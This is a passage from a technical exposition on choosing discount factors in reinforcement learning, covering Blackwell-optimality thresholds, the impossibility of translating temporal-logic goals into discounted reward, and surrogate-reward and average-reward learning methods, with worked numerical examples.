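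An ordinary corridor of ten states supports that view. The reward is 9 per step at one end, 10 per step at the other and zero in between. With r = 9, R = 10 and D = 9, Denis's formula (r/R)^(1/D) gives a discount-factor threshold of 0.988, or an effective horizon of 86 steps.

Asadi and colleagues also use their result to avoid starting with a high γ. Their version of policy iteration solves the problem with a discount factor of 1 − 1/e, then 1 − 1/e², and so on. After each attempt, it evaluates the resulting policy at the target discount factor and stops if no single change would improve it there. A designer with a valid upper bound on the threshold can use it as the target. If the true threshold is much lower, the algorithm will usually finish early, and the final check ensures that the answer is still correct. The expected running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and the noise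 parameters.

None of this extends to random transitions. Asadi and colleagues cite a 2023 proof that policy iteration on stochastic MDPs can take more than polynomial time even with added noise. The lottery suggests why, since slightly changing the ticket price and the prize hardly affects the threshold. The difficulty comes from the one-in-a-billion chance of winning, which noise in the rewards doesn't change.

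### When the learner does not know the numbers

All the explicit worst-case bounds require n, W and M, and a reinforcement learner often knows none of them. Estimating them from data does not solve this. If a learner tries every action in every state 1,000 times and uses the observed frequencies as probabilities, then M is 1,000. With ten states, the factor Mⁿ⁻¹ is 10²⁷. More data makes M larger and pushes the prescribed γ closer to 1, even though the learner knows more about the environment. Moreover, the bound applies to the estimated MDP, whose Blackwell-optimal policy may differ from the true MDP's if two actions nearly tie.

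A 2023 bound by Boone replaces these three numbers with the smallest difference in average reward between two policies. But as Allamigeon and colleagues point out, evaluating this bound requires computing the average-optimal policies, which are what the designer wanted to find.

*A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (2021) describes choosing the discount factor γ as the main challenge in learning Blackwell-optimal policies through discounting. It instead targets "nearly Blackwell-optimal" policies, meaning bias-optimal ones, which a learner can pursue without a discount factor.

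Research on learning fully Blackwell-optimal policies from samples began with special cases. Grand-Clément and Petrik describe a 2022 algorithm by Boone and Gaujal for a setting where Blackwell optimality reduces to bias optimality. Boone and Tuynman's later HOPE algorithm is more general and needs neither γ nor M, though a learner cannot always certify its answer.

A designer who can accept a small loss in average reward can use an easier bound on γ. Gaubert and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Wang and colleagues for MDPs in which the agent can always get from one recurring state to another. In these MDPs, a discounted-optimal policy comes within ε of the best average reward if γ ≥ 1 − ε/H, where H is the diameter, the longest expected travel time between two states under the best route. With H = 100 and ε = 0.01, this gives γ = 0.9999, regardless of the number of states or how closely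 matched two policies are. The designer still needs an estimate of H, and rare events can make H very large. If a winner in the lottery eventually had to return to the start, the expected travel time to the prize would be more than a billion steps.

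## Why temporal-logic goals do not translate into discounted reward

So far, the designer's goal has mostly been a sum or average of rewards. Many goals instead describe a whole run. For example, a robot should eventually reach its destination, or a pole should never fall over. The designer then wants the policy most likely to achieve the goal. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for such goals. It combines statements about the current state, such as "at the charger", with "and", "or", "not" and operators that refer to time. The main time operators are F ("eventually"), G ("always") and U ("until").

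| Goal | LTL formula |
|---|---|
| Eventually reach the goal | F goal |
| Always stay upright | G upright |
| Visit the charger infinitely often | G F charger |
| Eventually stay upright for good | F G upright |
| Avoid the trap until reaching the goal | (not trap) U goal |

The third formula is true if, at every moment, the agent will visit the charger again later. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, point out that standard test problems have these forms. Driving a car up to a goal is an "eventually" task, balancing a pole is an "always" task, and swinging a pendulum upright and holding it there is an "eventually always" task.

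An infinite run either satisfies a formula or does not, and a policy's satisfaction probability is the probability that a run it produces satisfies the formula. Reaching a goal after a million steps therefore counts as much as reaching it after five. If the goal is to make progress infinitely often, how often the agent makes progress doesn't matter either, as long as it never stops for good. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, compare a policy that is certain to make progress every ten steps with one that, with equal probability, makes progress at every step or never makes any. The first is better for this goal. But with a reward of 1 for each piece of progress, the second has the higher expected average reward, at 0.5 per step compared with 0.1.

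Every LTL goal is ω-regular, meaning that a machine with finitely many states can check whether an infinite run satisfies it. Some ω-regular goals cannot be expressed by any LTL formula, such as "send a signal on every even-numbered step" with anything allowed on the odd-numbered steps.

### Tracking progress with an automaton

The checking machine is an automaton that reads which facts are true at each step and updates its state. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le et al., 2024) gives the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. The automaton needs three states, for no visits, one visit and more than one. A run succeeds if the automaton reaches the "one visit" state and stays there forever.

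In general, success depends on which automaton states keep recurring. A Büchi automaton accepts a run that passes through marked states or transitions infinitely often. A Rabin automaton has one or more pairs of sets, and accepts a run if, for some pair, the run visits the first set infinitely often and the second only finitely often.

The car should turn in at the station the first time and drive past afterwards, so its best action depends on its progress as well as its position. The product MDP therefore pairs each environment state with each automaton state. A policy that picks one action per pair can then act differently at the station before and after the first stop.

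A run in a finite product MDP eventually settles, with probability 1, into an end component, which is a set of states and actions within which the agent can stay forever and travel from any state to any other. Some end components satisfy the goal. For the car, the only one is the component where it stays on the road after exactly one visit. The highest achievable probability of satisfying the goal is the highest probability of ending up in an end component that satisfies it.

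Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, conclude that reachability is the core of every ω-regular goal. To find the states from which it can succeed with certainty, the agent needs to know only which transitions are possible. It then has to maximise the probability of reaching one of those states. "Eventually reach the target" is therefore the natural goal for testing discounted reward.

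### A safe route and a risky one

Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 only when it reaches the goal. A safe route reaches the goal with certainty after 100 steps. A risky route reaches it after one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise traps the agent in a pit forever. The safe route has the higher satisfaction probability, but at γ = 0.99 its discounted value is γ¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, while the risky route's is 0.9γ ≈ 0.89. The agent takes the safe route only if γ⁹⁹ exceeds 0.9, so γ must be above about 0.99894.

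| Length of safe route | Success probability of risky route | γ must exceed | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.99894 | 940 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.999895 | 9,482 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.999898 | 9,851 |

For any fixed γ, a long enough safe route has a lower expected discounted reward than the risky one. At γ = 0.999, 107 steps are enough. Even a short safe route has a lower expected discounted reward if the risky one is nearly safe.

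In any one finite environment, a high enough γ makes the optimal policy maximise the probability of reaching the goal. The agent collects the reward at most once, so its expected undiscounted total equals this probability, and a policy that is optimal for any γ above the Blackwell threshold maximises that total. But the threshold depends on the transition probabilities, which a learning agent doesn't know at the start.

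Penalising failure fixes the agent's choice only in some cases. If falling into the pit gives a reward of −10, the risky route is worth 0.9γ − γ = −0.1γ, and the agent takes the safe route at every γ. But if there is no safe route, the agent stands still for a value of 0, although the risky route would succeed nine times in ten. Even when there is a safe route, the agent may still take the risky one. If the chance of falling is only 0.1%, the risky route is worth 0.989γ, which at γ = 0.99 is 0.98, compared with 0.37 for the safe route.

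### No reward works for all transition probabilities

Le and colleagues call it well known that LTL goals cannot be translated into discounted reward. They cite a result from *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021). That paper defines a translation as a procedure that takes the states, the actions, the facts true in each state and the goal, but not the transition probabilities, and returns a reward function and a discount factor. The translation preserves optimality if, whatever the transition probabilities are, every policy that maximises the discounted reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the goal.

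Alur and colleagues prove that "eventually reach the goal" cannot be translated into discounted reward, even in an environment with four states. The result holds even when the reward can depend on the entire history, so a cleverer reward function cannot solve the problem.

The proof starts with a choice between two actions. One leads directly to the goal with probability p and otherwise to a dead end. The other leads to a waiting room, from which the agent moves to the goal with probability q at each step.

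First let p = 1 and q = 0. The direct action always succeeds and waiting never does, so a valid reward must give the direct action a higher discounted value by some margin. Now lower p slightly below 1 and raise q slightly above 0. Waiting becomes the optimal choice, because unlimited attempts make it certain to reach the goal, while the direct action sometimes fails. But the discounted values hardly change. If q is small enough, an agent that waits will almost always still be in the waiting room when discounting has made any further rewards negligible. The change in values is then too small to close the margin, so the discounted agent still takes the direct action.

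With a reward of 1 at the goal, γ = 0.99, p = 0.99 and q = 0.0001, the direct action has a value of about 0.98 and waiting has a value of about 0.01. A high enough γ would give waiting the higher value, but a small enough q would then reverse the order again. Alur and colleagues note that a similar proof covers "always" goals.

The translation is difficult because a slight change in transition probabilities can make the probability of satisfying a goal jump, while discounted values change only slightly. Suppose standing still on a ledge is always safe and jumping off is always fatal. Now suppose instead that each step spent standing still carries a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal fall, and that a jump has a one-in-a-million chance of landing the agent safely for good. An agent that stands still for ever will eventually fall with certainty, so if the goal is never to fall to one's death,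 jumping is now optimal, although it always failed under the original probabilities. Alur and colleagues use an environment of this kind to prove a second result, which covers translations that may also modify the environment, for example by adding an automaton. As long as each step of the modified environment uses at most one step of the original, no translation of safety goals into discounted reward can guarantee that policies close enough to the discounted optimum are also close to optimal for the goal.

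### Two environments that a learner cannot tell apart

Yang and colleagues show that learning the temporal goal directly, without rewards, runs into a similar problem. They use the standard of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A PAC algorithm returns a near-optimal policy with high probability after a number of samples that depends only on the size of the environment, the tolerance and the required confidence.

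The argument uses two environments with the same three states. The agent starts in a neutral state, and its goal is to reach a good state. In the first environment, action 1 leads to the good state with a small probability p, and action 2 leads to a bad state with probability p. In the second, the effects of the actions are swapped. Otherwise, the agent stays in the neutral state and can try again. The agent cannot leave the good or bad state once it gets there.

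Always choosing the right action succeeds with probability 1. But for any policy, the success probabilities in the two environments add up to 1, so a policy that succeeds 90% of the time in one succeeds only 10% of the time in the other. Until the agent has seen a transition out of the neutral state, it has no evidence about which environment it is in. After N samples, the chance that it has seen none is at least (1−p)ᴺ. To keep the probability of returning a bad policy below δ in both environments, the algorithm therefore needs

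N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1−p).

For δ = 0.1, the number of samples required is 16 at p = 0.1, 161 at p = 0.01 and 1,609 at p = 0.001, growing roughly in proportion to 1/p. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no number of samples fixed in advance is enough for every environment.

The theorem covers every LTL goal. An LTL formula is PAC-learnable exactly when a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it, as with "reach the goal within 100 steps". For these formulas, Yang and colleagues build the product of the environment and an automaton, give a reward of 1 for success, and apply a known algorithm for undiscounted rewards over a finite horizon. For any other formula, there is either a run that looks successful but can still fail at an arbitrarily late step, as with "always stay upright", or one that looks like a failure but can still succeed, as with "eventually reach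 the goal". Yang and colleagues use that run to label the states of a pair of environments like the two above.

PAC algorithms do exist for discounted reward at a fixed γ, because very late events hardly affect the discounted value. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) applies discounting to the logic itself. "Always stay safe" then scores 1 − λᵏ if the agent stays safe for k steps and then fails, where λ is a discount factor below 1. This makes the goal learnable by changing it. Suppose an action carries a one-in-a-million risk of disaster at every step. An agent that repeats it for ever is certain to fail eventually, so its probability of satisfying the original goal is 0, but its expected score under the discounted version with λ = 0.99 is 0.9999.

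### Tests of existing algorithms

Yang and colleagues also checked whether published algorithms for LTL goals show this dependence on p. They combined five ways of turning a formula into reward with three standard learning methods, for a total of 15 algorithms. For each setting, they ran an algorithm repeatedly to estimate the probability that it returned a policy within 0.1 of the best satisfaction probability.

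The first test used the three-state environment, with five values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and 21 sample budgets from 10 to 100,000. At each p, the probability of learning a good policy rose from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve as the budget grew. The algorithms needed more samples to reach 90% when p was smaller. Yang and colleagues write that this number "grows exponentially", but they lowered p by a constant factor of about 3.2 from one setting to the next, so exponential growth across the settings is only growth as a power of 1/p, which fits the lower bound.

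In the second test, a robot had to cross a grid with trap squares to reach a goal. On ordinary squares, its probability of failing to move was between 0.6 and 0.9. Sample budgets ranged from 3,540 to 90,000, or 150,000 for algorithms that had not converged by then. The results were similar.

The two tests show that how many samples these particular algorithms need depends on a number the user doesn't know, so the user can't tell in advance when training has gone on long enough. They don't show how often the problem arises in practice, because Yang and colleagues built the first environment to be hard and the second covers a narrow range of probabilities.

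### Learning without a deadline

The theorem rules out guarantees after a fixed number of samples, but an algorithm can still find an optimal policy eventually. PAC learning becomes possible if the learner knows the smallest nonzero transition probability, so the algorithm by Palasamudram and colleagues guesses it. In stage k, the algorithm assumes that no possible transition has a probability below 1/2ᵏ and collects enough samples to find a policy within 1/2ᵏ of the best, with a failure probability of 1/2ᵏ.

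After finitely many stages, the guess is low enough to be correct. The failure probabilities of all the stages add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. Because there are finitely many policies with one fixed action per state, the tolerance eventually falls below the gap between the best policies and the next best. From some stage on, every policy the algorithm returns is therefore exactly optimal, but the algorithm has no general way to detect that it has reached that stage.

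Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, prove that Q-learning without a discount factor eventually converges, and they do so without estimating any transition probabilities. They fix the value of the goal at 1 and of every dead end at 0. Without discounting, the equation for a state's value can have many solutions if the agent can wait there forever. For example, if the agent can either stay put or take a route that succeeds with probability 0.9, the value v of its state only has to satisfy v = max(v, 0.9), which is true of every number from 0.9 upwards. Chang and Bansal therefore assume that no such waiting places exist, or that each has already been merged into a single state. Every run then ends with probability 1, and the convergence proof uses the expected time until it ends in place of the discount factor.

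### Average reward and the petrol station

Average reward solves the problem of the two routes. If the agent receives 1 per step forever after reaching the goal, its expected average reward equals the probability of reaching it. The safe route scores 1 and the risky one 0.9, however long the safe route is. For "always stay safe", the agent receives 1 per step until the first violation and 0 from then on. Alur and colleagues (2021) prove that these translations preserve optimality for all transition probabilities. Computing the reward requires some memory, because it depends on whether the goal or the violation has already occurred.

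Le and colleagues use a petrol station example to show what goes wrong without memory. In this deterministic example, a car on the road can keep driving or turn in at the station, after which it returns to the road. The goal is to visit the station exactly once, so every successful run consists of some driving, one visit, and then driving forever. Finite stretches of behaviour don't affect the long-run average, so a successful run's average reward is the reward for a step of driving, which is also the average for a car that never visits the station. Therefore, whenever the successful policies are optimal, never visiting the station is optimal too, whatever rewards the designer assigns to driving, turning in and leaving.

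Unlike the result for discounted reward, this one holds even if the designer knows the environment completely, including its probabilities. Discounting would not help. When the reward depends only on the current transition, there is always an optimal policy that takes the same action each time it is in a given state, and such a policy either never visits the station or keeps returning to it. Including the automaton's count of visits in the state removes the problem. The designer can then give a reward of 1 for each step on the road after exactly one visit, and 0 otherwise.

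Tracking progress toward the goal is not always enough. Suppose a robot should visit a charger infinitely often and has two options. The first takes it to a permanent charging dock with probability 0.99 and otherwise breaks it. The second has it wander forever, with a one-in-a-million chance of finding a charger at each step. The second option satisfies the goal with certainty. But if the robot receives a reward of 1 for each step at a charger, the second option averages about one millionth per step and the first averages 0.99, so maximising average reward favours the first. Alur and colleagues proved that no finite-memory reward that depends only on whether the robot is at a charger avoids this kind of error in every environment. Le and colleagues later proved that average reward can express every ω-regular goal if the reward's memory also records which transitions the agent has seen. In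 their general construction, that memory can be exponentially large.

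## Choosing discount factors for temporal-logic goals

A reward and discount factor chosen without knowing the transition probabilities cannot express "eventually reach the goal" in every environment. A suitable choice exists for any single finite environment, and most learning methods for LTL depend on this. They turn the formula into a surrogate reward, which is a reward and discount scheme designed so that maximising it approximately maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. The user has to choose the scheme's numerical values.

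The methods usually start from the product of the environment and a Büchi automaton. In this product, every LTL goal becomes "visit an accepting state infinitely often", where accepting states are those marked in the automaton. The most common type of automaton leaves some of its moves to the agent. For "eventually stay upright for good", the agent must at some point declare that it will not fall again. From then on, every upright step is accepting, and a single fall leads to a trap. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) compares such a move to a guess about the future. A wrong guess makes the run fail, but the agent can guess again in the next training episode.

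### A reward with two discount factors

The obvious scheme gives a reward of 1 for each visit to an accepting state and discounts every step by γ. This favours frequent visits, even though their frequency doesn't affect whether the goal is met. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, give the example of an agent with two actions. The first always leads to a loop that visits an accepting state every second step. The second leads with probability α to an accepting state where the agent stays forever, and otherwise to a dead end. Their discounted values are 1/(1−γ²) and α/(1−γ), so the agent chooses the second action whenever α exceeds 1/(1+γ), although the first always meets the goal. A higher γ extends this mistake to more values of α, because the threshold falls from 0.526 at γ = 0.9 to 0.503 at γ = 0.99.

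Bozkurt and colleagues use two discount factors instead, with γ_B smaller than γ:

| State | Reward | Discount on everything that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting | 1−γ_B | γ_B |
| Any other | 0 | γ |

A run that is always in accepting states has a return of (1−γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …) = 1, and a run that never visits one has a return of 0. Discounting can again be read as a chance that the run ends. In an accepting state, the run ends with probability 1−γ_B, and ending there gives a reward of 1. In any other state, it ends with probability 1−γ and gives no reward. A policy's value is therefore the probability that its run ends in an accepting state.

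For a policy that satisfies the goal, this probability should be close to 1, so the run must rarely end between accepting visits. For a policy that makes a few accepting visits and then fails, it should be close to 0, so the run must rarely end during those visits either. Hence both factors have to be close to 1, but γ has to be much closer. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that every policy's value approaches its satisfaction probability as γ approaches 1, provided that γ_B also approaches 1 and

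(1−γ)/(1−γ_B) → 0.

One choice that meets this condition is 1−γ_B = √(1−γ), which pairs γ = 0.9999 with γ_B = 0.99.

### Why the ratio matters

Take a policy that is certain to visit an accepting state every k steps forever. Measured from one of those visits, its value v satisfies v = 1−γ_B + γ_B γ^(k−1) v, so

v = (1−γ_B)/(1−γ_B γ^(k−1)).

With k = 10, γ_B = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, a policy that never fails is worth about 0.56. A rival policy that reaches an accepting state and stays there forever with probability 0.6, and otherwise fails, is worth 0.6. The learner therefore prefers the policy that fails 40% of the time. Raising γ to 0.9999 raises the value of the reliable policy to about 0.99, so the learner prefers it instead.

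The next table adds a policy that makes ten accepting visits in a row and then none. The policy satisfies the goal with probability 0, but its value is 1−γ_B¹⁰.

| γ_B | γ | Visit every 10 steps forever (true probability 1) | Ten visits, then none (true probability 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
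| 0.99 | 0.99999 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

Raising γ_B from 0.9 to 0.99 and γ from 0.99 to 0.999 brings both factors ten times closer to 1, but the reliable policy's value drops from 0.56 to 0.53. If the ratio (1−γ)/(1−γ_B) stays at r while both factors rise toward 1, this value tends to 1/(1+(k−1)r), which is 0.53 for r = 0.1. A user can therefore keep raising both factors at a fixed ratio without ever fixing the error.

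Bozkurt and colleagues also prove that, above some threshold for γ, every optimal policy has the highest possible satisfaction probability. The proof makes each policy's error smaller than half the smallest gap between two different satisfaction probabilities. That gap depends on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know, so the proof doesn't give a usable value for γ. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* calls the existing methods with optimality guarantees impractical, both for this reason and because they need too many samples.

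In their experiments, Bozkurt and colleagues used γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999. A simulated robot on a grid moved in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slipped to either side with probability 0.1 each. From one corner, the shortest way to a safe resting place carried a 20% risk of entering a forbidden square. After 100,000 episodes, the robot had learned a longer route with no such risk. Ordinary discounting fails on this choice between a safe and a risky route, but the scheme handled it here. However, the grid was small, so the result gives little guidance on how to choose the two factors when the safe route is much longer.

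### Setting γ to exactly 1

Since γ should be much closer to 1 than γ_B, one option is to set γ to 1. The reliable policy then has a value of exactly 1, however long it takes between accepting visits. Voloshin and colleagues do this and call it "eventual discounting". Their reward for an accepting visit is 1 instead of 1−γ_B, which only multiplies all values by the same constant.

Only failed runs are then scored incorrectly. Let m be the largest average number of accepting visits that any policy makes in its failed runs. Voloshin and colleagues prove that the policy their objective selects falls short of the best satisfaction probability by at most 2m ln(1/γ_B), which is about 0.20 when m = 10 and γ_B = 0.99. The inequalities in their proof give a bound half as large.

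In a finite MDP, m is finite but can be very large. Suppose a robot passes an accepting state on every step and has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking down each time. It is certain to break down eventually, so its satisfaction probability is 0. But it makes about a million accepting visits first, and at γ_B = 0.99 its scaled value is 0.9999. Bringing the bound down to 0.02 would require a γ_B of about 0.99999999. If there are infinitely many policies to choose from, m can be infinite, and the bound then gives no useful limit. Voloshin and colleagues describe the policies that cause this as impossible to tell from optimal ones "until the heat death of the universe".

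The earlier method by Hahn, Perez and colleagues adds a target state to the environment and redirects each accepting transition to it with probability 1−ζ. As ζ approaches 1, only a run with infinitely many accepting transitions is sure to reach the target, so the goal becomes a reachability problem. When ζ = γ_B, the probability of reaching the target equals the value under eventual discounting. A learner that discounts while solving this problem still needs a high γ. With an accepting transition every ten steps and ζ = 0.99, a run takes about 1,000 steps on average to reach the target, so the effective horizon must be much longer than that.

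Removing the discount, however, can give the Bellman equation more than one solution. Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024) show this with a three-state example in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*. From the start, one action leads to an accepting state and the other to a non-accepting state, and the agent stays forever in whichever it enters. The Bellman equation for the accepting state is v = 1−γ_B + γ_B v, whose only solution is 1. For the non-accepting state it is v = γv. If γ is below 1, the only solution is 0, but at γ = 1 every number is a solution. A learner that estimates the non-accepting state's value at 2 will therefore choose it over the accepting state and never correct the estimate.

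Xuan and colleagues prove that at γ = 1, the correct values are the only solution to the Bellman equation for a fixed policy if values are set to 0 in every rejecting component. A rejecting component is a set of non-accepting states that the policy never leaves once it enters. Finding these components requires knowing which transitions are possible. Xuan and Wang (2024), in *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward*, show that when the transition probabilities are known, starting every estimate at 0 is enough for the estimates to converge to the correct values. Estimates inside rejecting components then stay at 0 under repeated Bellman updates. Elsewhere the error shrinks because the policy has some chance of reaching an accepting state, where the discount factor γ_B applies.

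Their guaranteed convergence is slow. Every n+1 updates, the error bound is multiplied by 1 − (1−γ_B)εⁿ, where ε is the smallest transition probability and n is the number of non-accepting states outside the rejecting components. With γ_B = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and n = 5, the bound halves about every 42 million updates. The ordinary bound at γ = 0.99999 halves about every 69,000 updates.

Xuan and Wang evaluate a fixed policy, but starting the estimates at 0 isn't enough for an agent that is also searching for the best policy and learning from samples. Suppose the agent can either wait in a state or leave, and leaving succeeds half the time. A few lucky tries raise its estimate for leaving to 0.8, and its estimate for waiting, which is updated toward the higher of the two, rises to 0.7. Later the estimate for leaving falls to the correct value of 0.5. At γ = 1, the estimate for waiting is now updated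 only toward itself, so it stays at 0.7 and the agent waits forever. A discount factor just below 1 guarantees that the agent eventually gets the right answer, but this can be slow. At γ = 0.99999 with a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for waiting takes about 336,000 further updates to fall back to 0.5.

### Computing the factors from facts about the environment

Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, give the most guidance on which values to choose. They keep the two-discount scheme but let the reward for an accepting visit depend on a counter of earlier visits, with a maximum reward of U. The discount after a reward r is 1−r, so a constant reward of U gives Bozkurt and colleagues' scheme with γ_B = 1−U.

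The counter gives less weight to early visits, which may be misleading. Ten accepting visits followed by failure are worth 0.65 with a constant reward of 0.1. If the reward rises in equal steps from 0 on the first visit to 0.09 on the tenth, the same visits are worth 0.37. The learner does not have to learn separate values for each count, because the best policy doesn't depend on the count.

Their rule uses three quantities:

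- C₀, the expected number of accepting visits before a run enters a rejecting component;
- C₁, the expected number of non-accepting states before a run settles into a component that satisfies the goal;
- N, the expected number of steps between accepting visits after that.

According to the proof sketch, U = 1/C₀ and γ = 1 − 1/(C₀N + C₁) are sufficient. In one of the paper's test problems, C₀ and C₁ are at most about 10 and N is 1, which gives U = 0.1 and γ = 0.95.

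A user who doesn't know these quantities is supposed to replace C₀ and C₁ with |S|/p and N with |S|, where |S| is the number of states and p the smallest nonzero transition probability. The rule is sound when the user has true upper bounds on all three quantities, but these substitutes are not always upper bounds. In the ten-state lottery described earlier, where a ticket has to survive nine draws with a 10% chance each, |S|/p is 100, yet the agent passes through more than a billion non-accepting states on average before it wins. The rule would set γ to about 0.999, and the agent would then prefer a single gamble with a 10% chance of success to the lottery, which it is certain to win eventually.

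In easier environments, the same rule sets U lower and γ higher than necessary. For a frozen lake of 64 squares, where each move goes in one of three directions with equal probability, it gives U ≈ 0.005 and γ ≈ 0.99992. Shao and Kwiatkowska used U = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, and their agent still learned the optimal policy. In a sensitivity test on another problem, learning failed when they raised U to 0.5 or lowered γ to 0.9, but U = 0.01 and γ = 0.995 did not impair learning.

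The frozen lake also produced their largest saving in samples. The agent had to keep returning to one of two camps without ever falling into a hole. Two versions of the new method found the optimal policy after about 150,000 steps, while three earlier methods, including those of Bozkurt et al. and Hahn et al., had barely begun to converge after 1.2 million. Most of this saving had little to do with discounting, since both fast versions used "counterfactual imagining" and one of them did not use the counter at all. Because the automaton is fully known, the learner can work out after each real step what would have happened from every other automaton state, and update those estimates too. In a larger office environment, both the counter and counterfactual imagining helped. The agent took 97 seconds to converge with the counter alone, 70 with imagining alone and 28 with both.

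Voloshin and colleagues developed the same trick independently of the counter and found that it sped up learning in every test environment except a driving simulator. They could not compute the satisfaction probability in the environments with continuous states, so they judged success there by looking at the agent's behaviour.

### Average reward, solved with rising discount factors

Le and colleagues translate ω-regular goals into average reward using a reward machine, a device whose finitely many states serve as memory. After each transition, the machine updates its state and gives a reward that depends on both the transition and the state.

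The machine must not reward the agent merely for being in the right place. Suppose a robot should visit a charger infinitely often and is in a region where it could do so. If the machine gives a reward of 1 per step for being in the region, the robot can collect the full reward by standing still. Le and colleagues therefore have the machine assign one action to each state of the region, so that a robot following these actions keeps visiting every state there, including the charger. The machine gives 1 per step as long as the robot follows them, and nothing after it deviates. The reward no longer depends on how often the robot reaches the charger, so the robot that wanders with a one-in-a-million chance per step of finding a charger now averages 1 and does better than under the option that breaks the robot 1% of the time.

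Assigning the actions requires knowing which transitions are possible. If the designer knows this, the machine needs only about as many states as the automaton. If not, it records every transition seen so far and revises the assigned actions as the record grows. Even three combined states and two actions give 18 conceivable transitions and so 262,144 possible records, which makes the general construction more useful as a proof than as a program.

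The translation suits imperfect learners because a policy within ε of the best average reward is also within ε of the best satisfaction probability. To maximise the average reward, Le and colleagues return to discounting. In stage k, their algorithm uses γ = 1 − 1/k, which gives an effective horizon of k steps, and solves the discounted problem to within 1/k, with a failure probability of at most 1/k².

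A policy with a lower average reward eventually has a lower discounted value, by roughly k times the difference in averages. This gap grows while the tolerance shrinks, so from some stage on, only policies with the best average can pass. As with the staged algorithm by Palasamudram and colleagues, only finitely many stages fail. In the earlier example with a safe route of 100 steps and a risky one that succeeds 90% of the time, the safe route has the higher discounted value from about stage 940 on.

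The algorithm is guaranteed to converge to optimal policies, even if the user knows nothing about the transition probabilities. However, it cannot signal when it has converged, and the theory gives no limit on how long convergence takes. Le and colleagues describe the result as the first convergence proof for average-reward learning that makes no assumption about how the states are connected.

PAC algorithms limit the number of samples needed, but they require the user to know more. Some require the structure of the MDP or its smallest nonzero transition probability. Others require a mixing time, roughly the number of steps after which a policy's average so far is close to its long-run average. An older suggestion is to guess ever larger mixing times. Le and colleagues point out that this leads to approximately optimal policies for any fixed tolerance, but that it is unclear how to reach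 exactly optimal ones, because the mixing time grows as the tolerance shrinks.

### Learning in one uninterrupted run

The methods so far learn from episodes that start afresh. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that has only a single, endless run. Even if the agent can get from any place in the environment to any other, its automaton may get stuck. For the goal "eventually always at A, or eventually always away from A", the automaton has to commit to one of the two options, and after a wrong choice nothing the agent does can count towards the goal.

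One solution is to add an action that returns the automaton to its starting state while leaving the agent where it is. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each accepting transition and a penalty for each reset. It learns by differential Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the average reward and subtracts it from each reward, so there is no discount factor.

The user now has to set the penalty correctly instead of γ. Suppose the agent can pass ten accepting transitions in a row before its guess fails and it has to reset. With a penalty of 1, it nets 9 every 11 steps, or 0.82 per step. It will prefer this to a policy that satisfies the goal but passes an accepting transition only every ten steps, which averages 0.1 per step. The penalty has to exceed 8.9 for the agent to prefer the policy that satisfies the goal. Kazemi and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty always exists,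 but their formula for it depends on the lowest rate of resets among policies that keep resetting, which the learner doesn't know.

The method also requires that the agent can reach every state from every other, and that no finite stretch of behaviour can make the goal impossible. Visiting a charger infinitely often meets the second condition, but "never enter the trap" does not. Under these conditions the highest achievable probability of satisfying the goal is always 0 or 1, because an agent that can succeed at all can keep trying until it does. The conditions therefore exclude the case where discounting does most damage, in which the agent has to choose between a slow, safe route and a quick one that may be fatal.

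Kazemi and colleagues compared their method with two older ones, one by Hahn and colleagues and one by Bozkurt and colleagues. On each problem, they ran each method once with each of 200 random settings, for 10 million steps per run. On many problems, the older methods didn't learn a successful policy with any of the settings, while on every problem the new method learned policies that succeeded with probability 1 with some of them. Much of this advantage may come from the new method's reset action rather than from its use of average reward, since the older methods had no way to recover from a wrong guess. The comparison did not separate the two effects.

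When the older methods could restart in episodes and the researchers had tuned every method by hand, the new method was the fastest on three of ten problems, tied on one and slower than at least one older method on six. It took 1 second on a small frozen lake, compared with 10 and 20 for the older methods, but 16 seconds on a double grid, compared with about 3. A reset penalty of 1 was enough on eight problems, but one needed a penalty of 150.

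The paper also covers agents that should satisfy a goal and, subject to that, maximize average reward. Suppose a robot has to visit a charger infinitely often but earns 1 per step only while it is elsewhere. If it works for k steps between visits, it averages k/(k+2), so it needs k = 198 to come within 0.01 of the maximum. No fixed k reaches the maximum, but a robot that works longer before each visit than it did before the previous one satisfies the goal and averages exactly 1. The learning method approximates this by occasionally switching the agent into a mode where every step carries an extra penalty until it passes an accepting transition. In seven test problems, the learned policies satisfied the goal with probability 1 and had average rewards at or near the optimum.

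### Discounting the goal itself

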